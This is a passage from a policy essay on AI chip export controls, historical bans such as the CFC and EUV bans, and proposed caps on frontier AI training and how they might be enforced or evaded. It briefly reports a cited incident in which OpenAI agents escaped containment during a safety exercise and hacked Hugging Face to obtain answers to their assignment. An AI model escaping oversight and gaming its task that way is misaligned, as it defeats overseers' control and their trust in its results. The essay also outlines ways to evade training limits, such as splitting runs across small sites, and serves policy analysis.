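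Publishing licence data would do more. BIS could release the buyer's name, chip, quantity and decision for each application, perhaps six months late to protect commercial secrets. With that data, outsiders could have noticed New Matrix, the company with the empty office, without waiting for a newspaper investigation. If they also had records of meetings, they could check whether approvals rose after particular ones, though the licence data would not show what Huang and Trump said to each other.

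Rules against officials owning shares in companies they regulate require even fewer resources, and the University of Edinburgh reports calls for binding rules on conflicts of interest. Such a rule would have had to cover the president to remove the question about Trump's Nvidia shares.

Congress could also take some decisions away from the executive branch by writing chip limits into law. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying in September 2026 to remove or soften chip provisions in the annual defence bill. Their opposition suggests they expected a statute to be harder to change than a BIS rule. A statute would move some of the lobbying to Congress, where more people have to agree and most votes are public.

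## When substitutes undermine a ban and when they sustain it

Nvidia argues for keeping China dependent on American chips, assuming that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Chinese ones, which would then improve. If so, the controls are self-defeating, because a government that wants to deny a rival computing power gains nothing when the rival gets it elsewhere. Foreign encryption products undermined the American export rules of the 1990s in this way.

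Substitutes sustain a ban that is meant to end the use of a harmful product. People bought refrigerators containing ozone-destroying gases because they wanted cold food. Once another gas could cool the food just as well, they had little reason to break the law.

A legal substitute can greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter smuggling. Deterring a smuggler who stood to gain $50 million, with a 25% chance of punishment, took a loss of $150 million on top of confiscating the gain. If the seller could earn $20 million from the substitute instead, smuggling would only have to be less profitable than that on average, and a further loss of $70 million would be enough. If the substitute earned $40 million, confiscation alone would be enough.

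### The argument that chip controls build China's chip industry

The argument has three premises:

1. The controls raise demand for Chinese chips.
2. China would have invested less in its chip industry without them.
3. Chinese chips will catch up soon enough to matter.

The argument that export controls backfire by creating a Chinese rival fails if China would have built the same industry anyway. It also fails if Chinese chips stay well behind during the years the United States cares about, because the controls then achieve their purpose even while they help Huawei.

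### Demand for Chinese chips

AI chip sales in China have shifted substantially toward Chinese makers. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures for the first half of 2026 from the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in that period, down 44%, which implies about 1.2 million a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, an increase equal to about half of Nvidia's decline.

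These chip counts overstate Huawei's relative computing power, because its Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 and a third of the B200's.

Beijing has also pushed buyers towards domestic substitutes. In late 2025 it told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them. A Reuters review of tenders, cited by TechInformed, found that AI data-centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. The order excluded the H20 from these state-funded projects, although Washington was by then willing to license it.

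The H200 is a better test because the United States started allowing sales and Beijing mostly didn't want them. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 for each company, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. By November several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

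That month Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing kept protecting Chinese chip makers after Washington relaxed its rule, which suggests that selling China more chips now would not restore Nvidia's old market share. Critics of the controls can reply that earlier US cutoffs made China wary of American chips. That is plausible, but if it's true, the damage is already done, so it is a poor reason to lift the controls today.

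Chinese companies would buy far more American hardware if they could. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if a local product could replace these servers.

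Beijing's purchase limits are also a technology ban, and they show how substitutes can both sustain and undermine one. Officials want companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models), and Chinese chips are good enough for much of that work. They are weaker for training, so Beijing has had to allow exceptions, which analysts described to Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Some buyers have also brought in H200s through intermediaries and indirect routes.

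### Would China have invested less?

China was spending public money on chips long before October 2022. The state backed the founding of SMEE, a maker of chip-printing machines, in 2002 and began another programme in 2008. It set up its first national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. Blablová and Rahman note that in a 2017 plan, the government named hardware as one of China's weak points in AI.

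China's early lithography programmes produced little, and their main problem was a lack of customers. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that SMEE earned about $50 million from one machine in the early 2010s before dropping it for lack of interest. SMEE built a prototype of a better one in 2011 but has not sold it commercially. Chinese chip makers could buy foreign machines that worked, and they chose those instead. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times, speaking of domestic machines, that no manufacturer had "ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs".

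The controls changed that. Chinese makers of equipment for etching, cleaning and depositing material on chips have sold much more since their customers lost access to foreign tools. Besides bringing in money, these sales help toolmakers find out what is wrong with their machines, which they can do only when a factory runs them every day.

American export controls are only part of the reason China is building its own chip industry. Beijing would have funded one without them, probably heavily, since the Big Fund plans to deploy $48 billion in its third phase. But Beijing had been unable to make Chinese factories use Chinese equipment until the controls pushed them to. Nobody can say how much faster the industry has grown as a result. The two causes are also hard to separate because China stepped up its recruitment of foreign chip experts in 2019, around the time Washington restricted Huawei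 and began blocking the best chip-printing machines.

### How soon could Chinese chips catch up?

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, and its shipments in early 2026 ran at more than a million chips a year. But much of the silicon may have come from Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for Huawei shell companies after the controls began. The newer 910C combines two such dies, so that stock would be enough for about a million 910Cs. Part of Huawei's growth may therefore depend on a stockpile that was obtained by evading the controls and will run out.

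China's own chip production has been inefficient. In 2025, fewer than half of the advanced chips made by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. A factory with a 45% yield has to process twice as much silicon for each working chip as one with a 90% yield.

Memory is another limit on China's output of AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the American controls have also covered since December 2024. Chinese factories probably make more processor dies than they can pair with memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to fill the gap, and output of finished AI chips could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 if it succeeds. Until then, the memory control limits how many chips Chinese firms can make, even though the chip controls have given them more customers.

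Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Its programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained more than 90% of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Chinese chips passed 50% of their home market in 2026, but Nvidia still led in frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

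Whether this is "soon enough to matter" depends again on the purpose of the controls. DeepSeek's tests put the 910C at about 60% of an H100. If Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were all 910Cs, they supplied about 343,000 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 7,900 H100-equivalents for a year, so those shipments could in theory support 43 such runs. If the purpose is to keep every Chinese developer from training a particular model, smuggled chips had already defeated the ban, and Chinese chips would have been enough to defeat it without them. But Chinese chips remain far behind if the purpose is to limit China's share of the world's computing power, and Blablová and Rahman expected a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

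Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to a different substitute, better algorithms. It argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because developers can make models more efficient, citing DeepSeek as the example. This is a strong objection if the worry is developers reaching a fixed level of ability, which takes less compute to reach every year. It is weaker if the worry is who leads, because a developer with five times the chips can use the same algorithms. DeepSeek is also an odd example of doing without American chips, because it trained V3 on them.

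The evidence supports a weaker version of Nvidia's argument. The controls have helped Chinese chip makers find customers, which could hurt the United States considerably over fifteen years. But over the next three or four years, the controls still leave China with much less computing power than it would otherwise buy. The argument therefore deserves little weight from someone who expects AI to matter most in the near future, and more from someone who expects a long industrial rivalry.

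### The one machine China has never bought

Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a way of printing very fine patterns on silicon. ASML's machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma that gives off ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. Each machine costs around $250 million, weighs up to 180 tons and contains more than 100,000 components.

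The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the Dutch blocked a sale in 2019. ASML told Reuters it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, according to Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The ban has held for seven years, longer than any American chip control has gone without a serious gap.

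China has an inferior substitute in the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. It imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. A factory can use the best of them to make "7-nanometre" chips by printing a layer in several passes, but the extra passes add cost and chances for error. TSMC started producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres. (The names no longer correspond to any particular measurement on the chip.)

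China's progress toward its own EUV machine has been slow. In early 2025 a secret government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype, with Huawei coordinating much of the work. Former ASML engineers built it, some under false names, using parts from old machines and the second-hand market. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

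*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's production machines use several hundred watts. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. They suspected that some of the publicity was meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

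Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial use in 2037 to 2039. They took the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 and added 12 to 14 years, the time ASML needed from a comparable stage. This doesn't really contradict the 2030 estimate, since making a few working chips is much easier than building a machine that earns its owner money. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019.

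A forecast based on ASML alone could easily be wrong by years. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip ASML's dead ends, and it can hire people who worked on EUV there. But it also has to replace suppliers that were already the best in the world before EUV work began, such as the German lens maker Zeiss.

Low and colleagues expected Chinese DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips to reach large-scale use around 2035, but later events suggest somewhat faster progress on these older machines. Weeks after the forecast, in July 2026, The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026) that, according to one source, a Shanghai company was already producing machines of this general type for delivery within the year. However, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five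 machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and a factory would not come to depend on the machines until long after the first delivery.

The EUV ban held mainly because ASML was the only seller, its government was willing to block the sales, and the machines were too big to smuggle easily. ASML could also afford to comply because it could still sell to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Knowledge has been harder to contain. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with state support.

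### CFCs, a ban that mostly held

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere they break down and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Countries agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and soon tightened the cuts into a ban. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the world's use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 99%.

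Substitutes made the CFC ban affordable. Spray cans could use other propellants, some of them cheaper, and chemical companies developed new gases for refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a worldwide rule would bind its competitors too.

The new gases did not suit equipment people already owned. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, largely to refill old car air conditioners that were expensive to convert. The smuggling declined as those cars wore out.

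Poorer countries needed another reason to take part, because they had done little of the damage and wanted refrigerators too. The treaty gave them about ten more years to comply, and in 1991 a Multilateral Fund began paying the additional cost of converting their factories. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. China, the largest recipient, received about $150 million under one agreement to close its CFC production. The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join lost its suppliers in member countries.

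### The missing CFC-11

The ban's biggest known breach came to light in 2018. Atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been falling steadily, but after 2012 they fell only about half as fast. A team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. Old foam leaks the gas slowly and could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was making CFC-11 again.

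Locating the emissions required stations closer to the source. In 2019, scientists led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published an analysis that combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with weather models to trace where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world well enough to locate the remainder.

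The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In an industry of small firms that inspectors rarely visit, a substitute therefore only has to cost a bit more for people to cheat.

China stepped up inspections, and later measurements showed that this breach ended quickly. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to about their earlier level.

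The rise was small compared with the roughly one million tonnes of CFCs the world produced each year in the late 1980s, though the illegal production behind it was probably several times larger than the emissions, since most of the gas stays in the foam at first. About six years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. That delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total released over decades.

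Leaded petrol followed a similar course. Refiners had other ways to improve fuel, and most cars could run without lead. Countries stopped using leaded petrol one after another until Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Neither case shows that a ban will hold when the banned product is much better than any legal substitute.

### Which of these features frontier AI has

| | CFCs | EUV machines | Frontier AI training |
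|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few large chemical companies, later some small illegal ones | One | Few chip suppliers, but China is building its own |
| Best substitute | Other gases, nearly as good | Older machines, slower and costlier | Permitted models, good enough for many uses |
| How breaches show | Measurements of the air | A very large machine, with few possible buyers | Power use shows a large site but not its purpose |
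| Main losers | Producers, who could sell the replacements | ASML, which had other customers | Leading developers and chip makers |
| Harm from one breach | Small | One more factory tool | Possibly all of the harm |

The supply of frontier AI is concentrated, as supply was in both bans that held. But AI has no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 factories. Escaped CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone can test, while a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre.

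The last row is the most troubling because a training limit meant to prevent one catastrophic model could not survive cheating and correct it later, as the Montreal Protocol could with 13,000 tonnes a year.

### Could safer or narrower AI be the substitute?

Most customers of AI companies want particular tasks done, such as checking contracts or answering customers, and a permitted model may do these well enough. A drug company might do better with a system trained only on proteins and chemicals than with a frontier model. Chatham House observes that smaller models gain value as more people use them for specific applications. If such systems were good and legal, most users would lose little from a limit on training, and an illegal developer would have fewer potential customers.

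The substitutes would also have to suit the developers. DuPont could stay in much the same business and make money selling CFC replacements. An AI developer under a training limit could likewise sell permitted systems, but it would lose its chance of getting far ahead of everyone else, which may be much of what its investors are paying for.

A safer substitute will not satisfy buyers who want the capability a limit would forbid. Chemists could replace the refrigerants that destroyed ozone because people who bought refrigerators only wanted the cooling. With AI, the ability to work for days without supervision, or to find weaknesses in other people's software, is both useful and dangerous. An army that wants a better cyberweapon than its rival's will not accept a safer model that lacks that capability, and some of the governments that would have to agree to the limit want such capabilities.

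A narrower model isn't always safer, either. One trained only on biology could be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a general model that is good at everyday writing. The CFC replacements caused harm too, since many turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries had to agree in 2016 to reduce them.

Better algorithms would steadily improve permitted models. That would reduce the temptation to cheat, but it would also bring those models closer to the abilities the limit was meant to prevent. Regulators would have to keep testing the substitutes, and might later have to take some off the market after encouraging people to rely on them.

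## Proposed caps and bans on frontier AI training

Unlike an export control, a cap or ban on training would bind a country's own companies, and it would aim to stop an activity everywhere rather than keep the country ahead of a rival.

Training caps on domestic companies are easier to enforce than export controls, because American developers have offices, staff and bank accounts within reach of American courts, and chip brokers in China mostly don't. But a ban on a dangerous kind of model has to meet a much higher standard, since it fails if one developer anywhere trains such a model. Caps can also conflict with export controls, because a country that caps only its own companies gives up some of the lead that its export controls protect.

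### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's permanent ban covers superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only "match" human performance. Neither wording specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, and a model could meet one standard years before the other.

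The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, according to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and purely internal use by a company counts as deployment. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is hacking around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

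The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A run of that size takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, which cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour, so the pause would affect far more than the richest companies. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

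Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' earlier summary also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. *Reason* notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher who suspected that a model could automate AI research but kept working on it might therefore be guilty without intending to build anything illegal.

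If the pause ends only when a department is fully staffed, whoever does the hiring has a lot of power over how long it lasts. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed the pause could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok ban.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans.

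### Would it outlaw AI already in use?

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models that leading laboratories use today. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said current models have two of the traits the bill forbids: they "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers.

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A lawyer could dispute whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but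 it would be harder to argue that no current model automates any of it.

The sponsors don't seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest thing to a reply came two months before Reason published the objection, when Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause small models with none of the six traits, but that doesn't help a hospital that relies on a frontier model.

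Sanders and Casar could reply that they mean to cover today's most capable models, because those models are already dangerous. Sanders has cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This position is coherent, but it turns a limit on future training into a recall of products already in use, which is much harder to carry out.

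Reason is right about the bill's wording. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone if asked to bluff in a card game, so a ban on the ability to deceive would cover nearly all chatbots. A narrower bill could cover only systems trained after it takes effect, or set a measurable level for each trait.

Some supporters of regulation also think the plan goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI agency in testimony before the Senate in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he says that a temporary pause of even several years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent and unilateral ban.

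### The Compute Pause Button

An international limit would need machinery that no country has yet built. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out a design they call the Compute Pause Button. One of them is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The design has four main parts:

- **Compute limits.** They mention 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run, and 10^20 operations per second as a threshold for the speed of a cluster. A panel of experts would revise the limits regularly, and could adjust them when a new model matched earlier ones with less computing power.
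- **A chip registry.** Officials would track chips from factory to data centre, check the identity of buyers, and verify locations after sale. Governments could also set quotas for chip production.
- **Inspections.** Auditors would review supply chains and the logs of data centres.
- **Responses to violations.** Some chips would refuse unauthorised work. If that failed, regulators could seize illicit chips and fine data centres.

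Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with income tax, where employers withhold tax before paying workers and auditors look for cheating afterwards. They don't assume the political will or the technology already exists.

Their two example limits are poorly matched. Reaching the speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips at peak speed. A cluster just under that threshold could reach the training-run ceiling of 10^25 operations in about three days, and a cluster of only 790 chips could reach it in a year. To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would have to watch sites less than a hundredth the size of those covered by the speed threshold.

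Seizures and fines also depend on a government willing to impose them. If the government itself is the violator, other countries would need a different response, such as refusing to sell it chips. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol barred trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

### What hardware checks can do now

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close each is to practical use. The table shows the five that matter most for a training limit.

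| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now | Leaves out privately owned data centres |
| Software that recognises training | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised jobs |
| Power and heat monitoring | That a large site exists | Usable now, roughly | Climate simulations can look much the same |
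| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term | A customer can split its orders among companies |
| Operation counters on chips | How much training a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

The recognition software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on ten kinds of model, but most of its alarms would be false if training runs were rare. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 computing jobs, 100 of which are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors could still use it to decide where to look first.

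A tamper-resistant operation counter would measure the thing a training cap actually limits. Ansari describes three designs:

1. Engineers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops part of it from working without a valid licence. On an H100 they would take up less than 1% of the area, but an attacker with the chip could reach them physically.
2. A single guarded processor could supervise everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, though one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
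3. Manufacturers could adapt counters that the H100 already has. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because those counters are for finding faults and software can get at them.

Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's data centres. If they started now, it would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A treaty signed before then would have to rely on records, power data and site visits.

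Ansari argues that these devices don't have to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors use seals that a determined person can cut, because a cut seal is a sign that something is wrong. A chip that reliably showed signs of interference would serve the same purpose if somebody inspected it.

### A state that keeps a secret training site

A year-long training run of 10^26 operations needs 7,900 H100s. A state could put them on a military base, supply the electricity itself and turn inspectors away. Satellites might detect the heat, but they couldn't show what the chips were doing.

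The chip registry is a better defence, because a secret site needs untracked chips, but it would have to be extremely accurate. The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. If only 1% of them, about 200,000, went untracked, they would be enough for about 25 training runs a year of 10^26 operations each. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have already taken more than that number into China. A state that makes its own chips could also never register some of them.

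Iraq's nuclear programme is a warning for proposed caps and bans on AI training. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while it worked on a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors later gained wider access in many countries, which has helped, but each government still had to agree to it.

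Human sources may be more useful than satellites for detecting a secret frontier project. Such a project needs skilled researchers, who talk, change jobs and sometimes defect. A treaty could offer them protection and money for reporting violations. This is probably the most promising way to catch a state violating the treaty, although it is slow and unreliable.

### Training spread over many smaller sites

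If a developer divided a training run among 14 sites of 750 H100s each, every site would draw about a megawatt and stay just below 758 H100s, the scale at which American rules on rented computing power now apply. Even if splitting the run wasted a quarter of their output, the 14 sites could still perform about 10^26 operations in a year.

Distance is a problem because chips normally exchange results after every step of training. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that makes these exchanges less frequent. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, this cut communication by a factor of 500, and the resulting model was about as good as one trained the normal way.

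Training over the internet has lagged well behind the frontier. In November 2024, Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 1/1,700 of 10^26. The result is two years old and AI changes quickly, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum for what is possible than as a limit. Companies with fast private links have gone much further. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023.

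Dividing a run hides the sites much better than it hides the chips. The developer in the example needs 10,500 H100s, more than it would need at a single site, and has to buy or rent them from somebody. Cloud companies could add up what each customer uses and warn regulators as the total approaches a limit. To do this, they would have to start sharing those records with one another and identify customers who rent under several names. Ansari also notes that software that recognises training becomes less accurate when a job is divided among cloud companies.

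Splitting a training run should be a manageable problem where most chips are registered and most cloud companies cooperate. It adds much more danger when a state helps hide the chips.

### Better methods on permitted hardware

A developer can also gain a dangerous ability without breaking a training cap. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a run of 10^25 operations two years from now will match a run of 3.6 × 10^26 today, and even a perfect counter on every chip would record nothing unusual.

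AI could make this happen faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI has already doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Cotra works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic. She writes that, on a simple extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider whether better software alone could sustain this feedback loop. It could slow because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms and because each new system takes time to train.

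Those brakes suggest that limiting a developer's total computing power would slow the development of better methods more than limiting its largest run, because the developer would have to choose between running experiments, training models and serving customers. The moratorium on new data centres that Sanders proposed in a March bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would restrict total computing power. It would not affect existing data centres, whose chips can run better algorithms as soon as somebody finds them.

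The Sanders-Casar bill does cover this example, because its permanent ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of its training compute. Enforcing this ban is harder than counting operations, because somebody has to test the model after the developer has already trained it. A developer that keeps the model for its own use may not ask for a test.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would regulate the research process itself. He argues that a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people involved in the key decisions, is a more important and tractable target than compute thresholds. He doesn't think current evidence shows that such a loop is close. A rule requiring people to approve each new training run would be simple to write, and inspectors could ask for the approval records. But a developer could easily comply by having an employee approve every run without reviewing it,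 and a foreign government could ignore the rule without outsiders noticing.

### Why a limit might be enforceable

Supporters of a cap or ban can start with the chip supply, because governments that controlled sales by ASML and TSMC could require buyers to cooperate. A country that refused inspections would keep its old chips but fall further behind every year. China's chip industry weakens this threat, though it is still well behind.

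The scale of frontier training also makes a limit easier to enforce. Staying at the frontier takes enormous sites, which are easy to find, so a cheat has to use small ones. In the example of 7,900 chips, the cheat needs a year for a training run that a legal cluster of 100,000 could finish in 29 days. It can't easily repeat a failed run, and it has little hardware for using the model afterwards. If the limit covers every large site, other governments may have months to notice the violation.

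Governments also have reasons to obey a limit on AI training that they don't have with export controls. American chip controls hurt China, so it gains when they fail. Neither country gains from an AI system that escapes everyone's control, so each might accept a limit if it could verify the other's compliance. The idea has some support inside the industry. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, and that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act in the same week. Even a RAND strategy for securing American advantage recommends building technology to verify possible agreements, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports.

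Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, and American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory for years. That shows rivals can accept intrusive checks when both want the result. However, a training run is harder to verify than a missile because the chips it uses also have ordinary commercial uses, such as recommending videos.

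### Why it might not be

Opponents can cite the rivals' stated aims. Roll Call reported that in September Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and again rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If leaders believe that, they will see the other side's promise to stop as an opportunity. The reward for cheating also grows as more countries comply, because a secret developer gets further ahead of everyone else. By contrast, one extra missile made little difference to two countries that already had thousands of warheads.

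A limit adopted by the United States alone would be weaker still. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In theory, that is enough for about 350 training runs a year of 10^26 operations each. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the American pause would begin immediately, whatever China did.

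Military value makes cheating on a ban more likely. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, so a treaty with inspections might work better. But armies would value an AI model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's software, and they would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect the computers that run it.

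Falling compute needs are probably the most damaging objection because the problem grows with time. Inspectors may be able to find sites of 100,000 chips today. If the same ability takes a thirty-sixth of the computing power in two years, they will have to find sites with the equivalent of 2,800 chips, and the limit will have to cover far more companies and universities. Chip counters may not be widespread for another five and a half to eight years, and by then the sites they were designed to detect may be too small to matter.

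These arguments partly concern different periods and different violators. For the next few years, a limit backed by the United States and its allies could probably stop private companies in those countries from openly training much larger models. It would also make a large secret programme slow and risky. It probably couldn't stop a major state that had its own chips and was determined to train a single forbidden model. Supporters mainly need a limit to allow time for safety research or a stronger agreement, so it doesn't have to be permanent.

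### The Manchester Compact

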